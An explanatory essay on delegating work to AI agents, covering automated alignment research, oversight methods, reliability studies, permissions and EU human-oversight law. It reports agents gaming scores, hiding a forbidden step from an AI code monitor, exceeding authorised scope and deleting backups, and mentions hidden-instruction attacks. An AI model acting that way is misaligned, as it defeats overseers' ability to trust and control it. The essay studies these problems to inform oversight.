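In August 2026, an Anthropic team published evidence that agents can already do some of the experimental work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

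For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, try it on the small model and submit the result to a separate program for scoring. The score combined three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the program measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the new method had closed. It then took the geometric mean, which means multiplying the *n* results together and taking the *n*th root:

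score = (*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

The agents couldn't score well by improving on only some of the benchmarks. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. The program also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

The agents reduced all ten failures. For each one, their top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and almost always helped in simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour.

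The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. The comparison was unequal because the people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison either.

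The result supports Carlsmith's optimism about experimental research, but it doesn't refute Bowkis and colleagues, whose argument concerns work that no benchmark can score. Chen and colleagues make this distinction themselves. They chose these failures partly because they could use benchmarks fixed in advance to judge whether a method worked. People still had to decide beforehand that the benchmarks were good measures of deception or sycophancy. The choice of measures mattered a great deal, because when the agents worked on just one benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to others.

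Some agents also tried to raise their scores without doing the research properly. The team monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% in which it detected cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others built training data that imitated the benchmarks. A few hid a forbidden step from the AI monitor that had to approve their code. The true rate of cheating could be higher, because the 2.4% includes only detected cases.

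### Decomposition and debate

Decomposition and debate are two proposed methods of scalable oversight. Xu and colleagues tried a form of decomposition by dividing questions into smaller ones, giving some of these to people and combining the answers. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an earlier forum post, argues for building AI systems from smaller tasks, partly because a system that people judge only by its results may learn to game the measure.

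In debate, two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, and a person decides who won. Each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Ideally the debate comes down to one point that the person can judge without evaluating the whole answer. If the systems disagree about a long financial report, for example, that point might be whether a single payment appears in the ledger.

Bowkis and colleagues think both methods still leave people with difficult judgements. One smaller task in a safety assessment might be deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the next real system. Experts could easily disagree about that, and a mistake would put every conclusion that relies on the experiment in doubt. Decomposition can still help if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often that is true of alignment research.

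People also have to combine the answers. This is simple when a conclusion follows logically from its parts, as in the arguments that debate was designed to handle. But in a safety assessment, each part gives only a probability, and the probabilities may depend on one another, as they do in the ten papers.

These methods are hard to test on the tasks that need them most, because nobody knows the right answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge but other people can't. Researchers could then help the non-experts with decomposition or debate and see whether their verdicts move closer to the experts'.

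They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from these studies alone, and the first agent would be scored on how accurate those predictions were. People would have less to read and fewer connections to keep track of. But the first agent could score well by faithfully summarizing the original conclusions even if they were wrong.

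## Why AI failures are hard to predict

Reviewing AI work would take much less effort if the delegator knew where the mistakes would be. A director who knows that an agent makes mistakes only in reports on regions that sell through distributors can check those reports carefully and skim the rest. Without such a pattern, the director has to check every report carefully, even though most are right.

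### Three agents with the same score

People who call an AI system unpredictable may mean that it fails often, that nobody can tell in advance which cases it will fail on, or that its failures differ from one run to the next. Each of these can change without the others. Suppose three agents each prepare reports for 100 regions and get 80 right on average.

| Where the agent fails | Can the director tell in advance? | Result on a second attempt | Accuracy if the director takes the majority of three attempts |
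|---|---|---|---|
| Always on the 20 regions with distributors | Yes | Same failure | 80% |
| Always on the same 20 regions, with no visible pattern | No | Same failure | 80% |
| On any region, with a 20% chance each time | No | Usually right | 90% |

If the failures all involve distributors, the director can prepare those 20 reports by hand and delegate the other 80 with confidence. If the agent fails on 20 regions with nothing visible in common, the director can list them once somebody has found the mistakes, but won't know what to expect from a new region. If it fails at random, running it three times removes about half the errors. This works only if the attempts are independent and have no effect on the outside world, so it is useful for calculating a total but not for sending an email.

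### No safe range of easy tasks

Delegators often use a task's difficulty to predict failure. An accountant who can value a company can presumably add up a column of figures, so a client doesn't check the addition. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this reasoning works for language models, using 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families released between 2020 and 2023.

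The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting information. The researchers used people's expectations to give each question a difficulty score from 0 to 100, which estimates the percentage of people who would get it wrong. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored about 35, for example. The researchers worded each question in 15 ways and sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, where an avoidant answer is a refusal or text that doesn't answer the question.

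Models got worse as questions became harder for people, so human expectations were somewhat useful. But there was almost no level of difficulty at which a user could safely stop checking. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, and still failed some easy ones. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right. The one clear exception was GPT-4 on science questions, which it answered almost perfectly up to medium difficulty.

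Larger models with more training in following instructions also avoided fewer questions. They gave more correct answers, but also more plausible wrong ones where earlier models had produced nothing usable. Much of the earlier models' avoidance was nonsensical text rather than a wise decision to decline hard questions, but a user can see at once that a nonsensical reply has failed. A reviewer has to catch a plausible wrong answer, and in a second study Zhou and colleagues found that people often marked such answers as correct. People could recognise difficult questions, but they didn't reject more of the answers to them. Error rates were low and review was good at the same time only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, both of which are easy to check.

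These results are now dated, and the study left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering. Most of its participants weren't experts. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected failures from four later models. OpenAI's o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". Hand-picked examples like this show that the problem still existed, but not how common it was.

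### How consistent current agents are

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, examined 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks: GAIA, which tests general research and file handling, and τ-bench, in which an agent handles airline customers' requests. They ran each task several times and measured outcome consistency as the average over all tasks of

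(2*s* − 1)²,

where *s* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that fails on the same 20 regions every time therefore scores 1, while one with a 20% chance of failing on any region scores 0.6², or 0.36.

The project's results pages, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and its counterpart *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, allow a direct comparison.

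| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Chance that a successful attempt had higher confidence than a failed one | 57% | 72% |
| Share of accuracy kept when requests are reworded | 87% | 100% |

Accuracy rose by 19 points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, while consistency hardly changed. The paper describes five attempts at each of the 26 tasks, but these percentages fit three, which allows a rough reconstruction of the results. GPT-5.2 failed every attempt on seven or eight tasks and had mixed results on six. GPT-5.5 failed every attempt on only two or three and had mixed results on five. The newer model mostly gained tasks that the older one had never completed, while nearly as many tasks as before had mixed results. The sample is so small that one task accounts for the whole change in consistency.

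Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. The conclusion depends on two benchmarks, one harness for each, and the researchers' choice of what to average. Companies have also released stronger models since. It would still be a mistake to assume that an agent is more consistent because it is more accurate.

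The models' calibration did improve, meaning that their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that gets 80% of reports right could achieve this by attaching 80% confidence to every report, which wouldn't help the director choose which ones to check. Sending the least confident answers to people, as in the fact-checking experiment, works only if agents are more confident when they succeed than when they fail. The models got better at making this distinction on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. The agents also rated their confidence after finishing, so the rating could help a reviewer but comes too late for somebody deciding whether to delegate the task.

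A flawed benchmark can make an agent look less predictable than it is. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the key. When Rabanser and colleagues excluded those tasks, calibration improved markedly, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong.

A model's performance can also vary greatly between runs of the same task. *Beyond accuracy*, a study of twelve models on a medical assessment task, ran each model three times. Several were flawless on one run and failed completely on another. Someone who had seen only a flawless run would have ranked that model among the best.

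Repeated agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions, so asking a second model would have added only false reassurance. In AM-Bench, repeated runs produced identical reports even though only some of the runs had broken the rules.

### Small changes to an instruction

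A delegator rarely sends exactly the same request twice. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models remain reliable when requests differ slightly. It starts with IFEval, a benchmark of 541 requests with requirements that a program can check, such as a request for a blog post about sleep with at least 400 words, and adds nine variants of each. Three variants only reword the request, three add a harmless extra requirement, and three change a detail of the task or requirement, such as asking for around 450 words instead. A model counts as reliable on a request only if it passes the original and all nine variants.

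GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original requests but was reliable on only 78.4%. Another commercial model passed 95.6% of the originals and was reliable on about 72%. Someone choosing between them by accuracy would have seen a difference of 0.3 points, although their reliability differed by about six points.

Part of the drop is expected, because passing ten tests is harder than passing one. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each version, independently of the others, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. It did better than that, which suggests that its failures clustered on particular requests. Rewording alone caused a smaller drop, with GPT-5 passing the original and all three reworded versions for 90.4% of requests.

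Even so, success on one request doesn't guarantee success on similar ones. In a pilot experiment with Qwen3-8B, a small model, changing a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make many previously successful cases fail, though the change seems too small to matter. The τ-bench results suggest that newer models may be less sensitive to wording, since GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy overall when the researchers reworded the customers' requests. But gains on some tasks could have offset new failures on others.

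### Whether longer tasks fail less consistently

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of a model's error is consistent and how much varies between attempts. They split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is how much individual attempts differ from that average. The study reports "error-incoherence", the share of total error that comes from variance.

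On a single pass-or-fail test, a model that passes with probability *s* has an error of 1 − *s*. This error splits into a bias part, (1 − *s*)², and a variance part, *s*(1 − *s*), so the share from variance is *s*. A model that always fails has a variance share of zero. If a model's pass rate rises from 50% to 90%, its variance share also rises from 50% to 90%, while its error falls from 50% to 10%. A model with a high variance share can therefore be a very good one whose few remaining errors are unpredictable.

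Hägele and colleagues found that when models reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error came from variance. They tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety, and collected at least 30 responses per question in most tests.

Longer tasks are usually harder, which might explain the pattern by itself. To separate length from difficulty, the researchers compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were less consistent, although their accuracy was similar. This is fairly good evidence that difficulty doesn't fully explain the pattern. It doesn't show that extra reasoning causes the inconsistency, since a model may reason longer because its uncertainty was already high.

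The paper concludes more broadly that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This conclusion drew a good deal of criticism. The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the technical meaning of "incoherence" gets confused with the everyday one. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments are also compatible with other conclusions. According to *A variance-first framing for drift and long-horizon reliability*, the paper's author has since suggested a narrower label, something like error consistency across samples. That label fits the experiments better, because varied answers to science questions are weak evidence of whether an agent would pursue a goal consistently. The models tested are also no longer current.

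The distinction between bias and variance matters to a delegator because it determines whether repeating a task helps. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers to the same question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias stayed the same. A misunderstanding of the request is often a form of bias. If an agent always misreads "sales" as gross sales, ten attempts will produce ten reports with the same error. Hägele and colleagues accept that bias could dominate where developers specify goals poorly, a problem their tests mostly avoided by having clear right answers.

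### Documents that deteriorate

Long jobs also give errors more chances to occur. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured these errors without an answer key. They asked a model to change a document, then asked it in a separate session to reverse the change. If the model made no errors, the final document would match the original. In one example, the model split an accounting ledger into a file for each category of expense, then merged the files back in date order.

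The benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of documents and tasks from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. A program scores how closely the two versions match in meaning. In a recipe, writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g doesn't lower the score, but changing 200 g to 800 g lowers it a lot. The researchers chained ten of these round trips, for a total of 20 edits. They tested 19 models, five of which are shown in the table.

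| Model | Content preserved after 2 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with at least one severe failure by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 72% |

Performance on a short trial did not reliably predict performance on a long job. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were nearly 16 points apart after 20. Most round trips were close to perfect, and at least 80% of the loss came from a few severe failures, each lowering the score by at least 10 points, rather than from a steady accumulation of small mistakes. A delegator who checked the first few edits might therefore find nothing wrong and stop checking before a serious mistake occurred.

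Weaker models mainly deleted content, whereas the strongest ones mainly altered it. A changed figure is often harder to notice than a missing page.

Results depended heavily on the field. Laban and colleagues called a model ready for delegated work if it preserved at least 98% of the content after 20 edits. For Python code, 17 of the 19 models met that standard, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best overall, met it in only 11 of the 52 fields. A programmer's good experience with an agent is therefore weak evidence about how well it will edit a set of accounts.

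In *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Microsoft describes the study's benchmark as a stress test with a simple harness and little human checking between edits. The benchmark doesn't measure task success or user satisfaction, and commercial systems can add checks and specialised tools. In the experiment, four GPT models did about six points worse on average with the harness's tools than without them, but a better harness might have produced a different result.

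Users also rarely ask an agent to undo everything it has just done. A missing detail might have been lost during the reversal, in which case someone who only wanted the ledger split would have received good work. The percentages are therefore not estimates of the damage from 20 ordinary requests. Models are also improving quickly. GPT-4o preserved 14.7% of the content after 20 edits, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, preserved 71.5%.

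### A small risk at every step

If each step of a job succeeds independently with probability *s*, all *n* steps succeed with probability *s*ⁿ. At 99% per step, 100 steps all succeed only 37% of the time.

| Success per step | All of 10 steps | All of 100 steps | All of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The calculation assumes that every step carries the same risk, that one failure spoils the job, and that nobody repairs it. If the agent notices and fixes half its errors, its chance of completing 100 steps that are each 99% reliable rises from 37% to 61%. The chance can also be lower than calculated, because an early mistake may cause later ones. An agent that opens the wrong ledger at step 3 might carry out the next 97 steps correctly and still produce a useless report.

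The document experiment gives a rough test of these assumptions. GPT-5.4 had a severe failure during the first round trip in 13.9% of runs. If every round trip had carried that risk independently, 78% of runs would have had at least one severe failure after ten. Only 55% did. One likely reason is that the risk was concentrated in certain documents and tasks, so some runs failed early while others, such as those with Python code, remained at low risk throughout. The simple formula overestimated the risk on average, but it would underestimate the risk for someone delegating work on fragile documents.

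### What a clean record can support

Suppose the director has checked 300 of an agent's reports and found no mistakes. This doesn't prove that the agent never fails. If its true failure rate is *r*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. For all but the smallest samples, the answer is close to

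*r* = 3/*n*,

which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 300 clean reports, the director still can't rule out a failure rate of 1%, because an agent that fails that often would produce 300 clean reports in a row about one time in twenty. The 1% is a bound, not an estimate, and the true rate may be much lower.

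What 300 successes show depends on what counts as a trial. If each success was a single step, the results are consistent with a 1% failure rate per step, and a job of 100 such steps might then succeed only 37% of the time. If the steps came from three complete jobs of 100 steps each, the director has seen only three jobs, and the upper bound on the failure rate per job is 63%. Testing 300 complete jobs avoids the problem, but it takes much longer.

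The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed every failure, so a clean record is weaker evidence when the work is harder to judge. A director who accepts 70% of wrong reports notices only 30% of failures, so 300 approvals are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 3.3%, instead of 1%. If the director can't recognise a certain kind of mistake at all, no number of approvals can show how often it occurs.

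Above all, future cases have to resemble the tested ones. Suppose only three of the 300 reports covered regions with many returned products. The agent got all three right, but with so few cases, the upper bound on its error rate for such regions is still 63%. If the company then expands and a fifth of its reports cover such regions, more than one report in ten could be wrong, and this would be consistent with everything the director has seen. A new model or a change to the harness raises the same difficulty, because the old record belongs to a different system. A slightly different instruction can also raise it, as the variants of IFEval show.

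A good track record can thus support a claim such as "on reports like these, with this version of the agent, mistakes we would have noticed occur less than 1% of the time". That may be enough for a draft that a colleague will read anyway. But the track record doesn't identify which report will be wrong, and it provides very little evidence about rare disasters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign while some are catastrophic. To show that a catastrophe happens less than once in 10,000 jobs, the director would need about 30,000 jobs without one.

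Few delegators will have a record that long, and in some fields collecting one would be impractical. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion flight hours without such an error. Industries with such targets also study how their systems can fail. For example, the US nuclear regulator models thousands of possible reactor failures.

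## What dependable delegation requires

The director can't tell from 300 clean reports which later report will be wrong, so delegation has to be safe even when a mistake comes as a surprise. It can work like a fuse, which protects a house by limiting the damage from any appliance that fails, even though nobody can predict which one will.

Delegation is more dependable when the loss from a failure is limited, people can undo what the agent does, somebody checks the result in a way that doesn't repeat the agent's errors, the agent has clear permissions, and a person with enough time, knowledge and authority can refuse the result. Few tasks meet all five conditions, but a strong condition can partly compensate for weakness in another.

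### Limiting the cost of a failure

Suppose a correct report saves the director three hours, and a failed one costs at most *C* hours. If the agent fails with probability *f*, delegating pays off on average when 3(1 − *f*) is greater than *fC*. The failure rate therefore has to be below

3 / (3 + *C*).

The last column of the table gives the number of trials without a failure that the director would need to be 95% confident that the agent's failure rate is low enough. These numbers hold only if somebody would have noticed every failure.

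| Largest possible loss *C* | Highest failure rate at which delegating pays | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 75% | 3 |
| 40 hours | 7% | 42 |
| 3,000 hours | 0.1% | about 3,000 |

A director who doesn't know how often an agent fails can still delegate to it if the possible loss is limited. For example, the director can try an agent that nobody in the company has used before if the worst outcome is a wasted hour. Even a long record of good work isn't enough to justify delegation when the agent could destroy the customer database.

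A limit on an agent has to hold even when the agent misbehaves. Tomašev and colleagues discuss AP2, a payment standard in which the delegator signs a mandate that lets an agent spend up to a set amount. An agent with a $500 mandate to book a flight can't spend $600, even if it misunderstands the task. But the mandate limits only spending, so the agent could still book the wrong flight or send the traveller's passport number to a stranger.

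A spending limit on each job doesn't limit total spending. If 1,000 agents can each spend $500 and all run on the same model, one fault in that model could cost $500,000 in a morning. Tomašev and colleagues list dependence on a few underlying models among the main threats to a network of agents.

If a step can be undone, a failure can still be corrected when it is found late. Tomašev and colleagues would let the system automatically hand a failed step to another agent if the step is reversible, but they want the system to stop or call a person if the step is critical and irreversible.

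Undoing a mistake depends on having a copy that the agent can't reach. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's backups along with its live database. Asking the agent to reverse its own edits is also risky. The models that Laban and colleagues tested often damaged documents when they did this, so the director should keep the original file.

### A check that fails differently

An independent check can catch mistakes that look right to the agent that made them. Suppose two reviewers each accept 30% of wrong reports. If their oversights are unrelated, both will accept only 9% of them (0.3 × 0.3). If the second reviewer misses everything the first one misses, the second review catches nothing new and the figure stays at 30%.

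A director who forgot about returns when writing the request is a poor second reviewer. An accountant who works from the ledger and the company's sales policy is more likely to notice the mistake.

Tomašev and colleagues describe four ways to verify a result. The delegator can inspect it, a trusted third party can audit it, a cryptographic proof can show that a program ran correctly on the agreed data, or several agents can check it, with those in the majority sharing a reward. The last two are weak at catching a misread task. If the delegator wants sales after returns but the program adds up gross sales, the proof will still confirm that the program ran correctly. If most of the agents also take "sales" to mean gross sales, the one that correctly deducts returns loses its reward.

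### Dividing a task until each part can be checked

These methods belong to a larger framework. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, which they published at Google DeepMind in February 2026, Tomašev and colleagues propose that a delegator weigh eleven properties of a task before deciding who should do it and how closely to supervise them:

- its complexity, duration, cost and need for resources such as tools or data;
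- its criticality, meaning how bad a failure would be, and the uncertainty about how it will turn out;
- its reversibility;
- its constraints, and its contextuality, meaning how much background (some of it perhaps private) the worker needs;
- its verifiability, and its subjectivity, meaning how far success is a matter of preference.

If a result is easy to verify, the delegator can give the task to an agent they hardly know. Open-ended research needs a trusted worker or expensive supervision. A subjective task, such as designing a compelling logo, needs a person who says what they value and gives feedback on several versions. Some tasks are so short, predictable and unimportant that the procedure would take more effort than the task is worth.

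A shorter list may be easier to use. In *What should you actually ask an AI agent to do?*, Aliffi suggests that engineers consider how much damage a mistake could do, whether they could reverse it, how ambiguous the task is, and how well they can observe the agent. They should have a stronger reason to delegate when the stakes are higher.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose a rule that they call contract-first decomposition. It works roughly as follows:

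1. The delegator divides the task into parts.
2. For each part, the delegator looks for a precise check, such as a software test.
3. If a part is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the delegator divides it again.
4. The delegator assigns a part only once a check exists, and states what evidence the worker must supply. An agent that can't supply it has to turn the job down.

This works well for the sales total. The parts are to extract the transactions, deduct returns, and add up what remains. An accountant can check each part against the ledger.

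The summary for the regional leads is harder to check. Suppose it has ten sentences, each of which the accountant can confirm. Eight describe growth in the north, one says that sales in the south fell by 12%, and one gives the company's total. None mentions that the company's own warehouse left the south without stock for three weeks, so the summary is unfair to the southern lead even though every sentence is correct.

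The director could add a question about whether the summary leaves out anything important. That question is as subjective as the original one, so the rule requires the director to divide it again into questions with clear answers, such as whether the summary mentions returns or stock shortages. But only a director who already knows that shortages matter will ask about them. The rule has replaced some judgement of the result with understanding of the task beforehand, and it can't produce a question about something nobody has thought of.

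Following the rule can also leave out the purpose of a task entirely. When Xu and colleagues had a model divide up a conversation in which an AI tutor promoted a malicious link, the model produced ten questions about gardening and none about the link.

Tomašev and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They note that a criminal could divide an illegal project into tasks that each look innocent, with the harm visible only when somebody combines the results. An honest agent can accidentally create a similar mismatch between the parts and the whole. Tomašev and colleagues also accept that people may disagree about subjective work even with a precise scoring guide, and that some errors are discovered long after the task is complete.

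For such cases, they propose that the agent put down a deposit. The work counts as successful unless the delegator challenges it within a set period, and a panel of human experts or AI agents can decide any challenge. But the southern lead, who is the most likely to notice that the summary is unfair, isn't a party to the contract and may not read the report in time.

The paper presents a design but doesn't test it. Its claim that the rule makes every delegated objective verifiable is too strong, but dividing a task still shows which parts a test or an accountant can settle, and leaves the director more time for the others. Tomašev and colleagues allow the delegator to reserve some parts for people, and somebody should also judge the assembled report.

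### Why delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment

A director who is tired of dividing tasks might prefer an agent so good that it could take any decision at all. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, examine what this would take. They presented the paper at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Their model makes these assumptions:

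- The person and the agent are both ideal reasoners. They assign probabilities to a finite set of possible situations, learn correctly from evidence, and choose whatever has the highest expected value by their own standards.
- The person is uncertain about what the agent believes and wants, but the agent is certain of its own beliefs and wants.
- The range of possible decisions is very wide. For example, if two acts are possible, so is doing one of them in some situations and the other in the rest.

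There are also some technical assumptions, including one about how the agent breaks ties. The person is willing to delegate everything if, for every possible decision, she expects delegating to turn out at least as well as any option she could choose herself.

If she and the agent want the same things, an earlier theorem by Dorst and colleagues applies. She should delegate everything exactly when she totally trusts the agent's estimates. For any quantity *X* and any threshold *t*, this means that

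E[*X* | the agent expects *X* to be at least *t*] ≥ *t*.

The left side is the value she would expect after learning what the agent expects. For instance, if she learns that it expects sales of at least $2 million, she must expect at least $2 million too.

The new theorem covers agents whose values may differ from hers. Imagine that she learns exactly what the agent believes and wants. She should delegate everything if and only if the following is true for every set of beliefs and wants the agent might have, and for every pair of acts *a* and *b*:

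if she would now strictly prefer *a* to *b*, the agent also strictly prefers *a* to *b*.

To prove this, suppose that for one possible set of the agent's beliefs and wants, she would prefer *a* but the agent would choose *b*. The range of decisions is wide enough to include a choice between two options that differ only when the agent has those beliefs and wants. If she delegates this choice, she gets *b* where she wanted *a* and gains nothing elsewhere to make up for it, so she should have kept the decision. The agent can therefore differ from her only where she has no preference, which is why Herrmann and colleagues call the required alignment near-perfect.

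The theorem doesn't show that a slightly misaligned agent does much harm, because even a disagreement worth one cent breaks the condition. The theorem also describes ideal reasoners, and neither people nor language models are ideal. Herrmann and colleagues argue that the problem can only be harder with systems whose aims nobody can inspect. That is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

Narrow delegation requires much less agreement, as their example of a bet on rain shows. The person thinks the chance of rain is 50%. The agent's forecast is always 60% or 40%, and she is sure it is far too cautious, because it always rains after a forecast of 60% and never after one of 40%. Somebody will offer her a bet that pays $1 if it rains, but she doesn't know the price yet. The table shows the average result at three prices.

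| Price of the bet | If she decides | If the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | She accepts and gains $0.20 | It always accepts and gains $0.20 |
| $0.50 | She breaks even | It accepts only when rain is coming and gains $0.25 |
| $0.90 | She declines | It always declines |

She should delegate, because the agent never does worse than she would and does better at some prices. But they would still disagree about the third bet. If she knew the forecast was 60%, she would be certain of rain and glad to pay $0.90, but the agent would decline.

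The disagreement is harmless only because the range of bets is narrow. Suppose someone could offer the $0.90 bet so that it counted only after a forecast of 60%. She would accept and make $0.10 whenever it counted, while the agent would refuse. If that bet were available, delegating every decision to the agent would risk a worse result for her.

A person can also delegate if they expect good results on average, even though the agent would handle some decisions worse than they would. For example, people who would rather not pay a financial adviser's fee still hire one because the advice is worth more to them.

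The result also depends on what Herrmann and colleagues call reach, the range of problems and options open to the agent. In one example, Alice may open any of three boxes, some of which can lose her money. If she faces one at random and opens it only when the odds are acceptable, she makes $0.67 on average. Bob has the same beliefs and values but can also open two boxes that never lose money, which raises the average to $1.90. Alice should therefore delegate to Bob even though his judgement is no better than hers. Reach can also do harm, because an agent with access to every company system can do things much worse than anything the director would have done alone.

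Companies might learn from experience which decisions to delegate. The extended version of *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) describes simulations in which a person tries delegating and not delegating many times and gradually learns which works better. It recommends this approach only where the stakes are low or the situation repeats, because a person can't keep learning after a mistake that ends the trials.

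### Permissions that the software enforces

Permissions narrow a broad delegation. They also guard against harm that doesn't show in the output, such as an agent reading everyone's commission payments while calculating a correct total. But an instruction to leave a folder alone works only if the agent follows it.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI decided in September 2026 to shelve the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. The reported reasons included the model's failure to stay reliably within its authorised scope. Writing a request more clearly may not help if the model exceeds the scope it was given.

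One decision about one model doesn't show how common the problem is. In AM-Bench, agents with complete instructions broke a constraint in only 1.3% of runs, but at that rate an agent preparing 300 reports would break a constraint in about four of them. For private salary data, the director would presumably want a lock on the folder as well as an instruction.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest using access tokens to limit what an agent can do. A token might let an agent read files in one project folder but not change them or open any others. If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, it can pass on only the access that part needs. MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools, doesn't support such limits by itself, because it gives an agent either all of a tool's functions or none.

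Enforcement has gaps too. An outsider might hide instructions in a document that lead an agent to misuse its legitimate access, which computer scientists call the confused deputy problem. Locking a folder doesn't help if the task requires the agent to open it, so it is safer to give access only for as long as the job takes.

Software also can't enforce a limit that nobody thought to set. Aliffi argues that much of the risk arises when someone decides what to hand over, before the usual controls, such as restricted access and activity logs, take effect. The director still has to know that the commission payments are in the folder.

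### Human sign-off as a rule

The last condition, a person who can refuse, makes up for gaps in the others. Neither the permissions nor the tests caught the warehouse shortage, but a person who knew about it could have held the report back. Many organisations therefore want a human to approve AI work, and the European Union has made human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, education and migration.

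According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text of the AI Act as amended in July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
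- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The organisation that uses the system has duties as well. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

Neither article requires a person to approve every output. Article 14 comes closest, with a rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

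These duties don't apply yet. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Under the earlier timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, explains that technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says the standards will set out how providers can comply.

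Human fact-checkers improved on the AI's results in the experiment by Jain and colleagues, but many other experiments found little or no benefit from human oversight. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people treat oversight as a panacea. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, exaggerates when it claims there is no evidence that oversight works.

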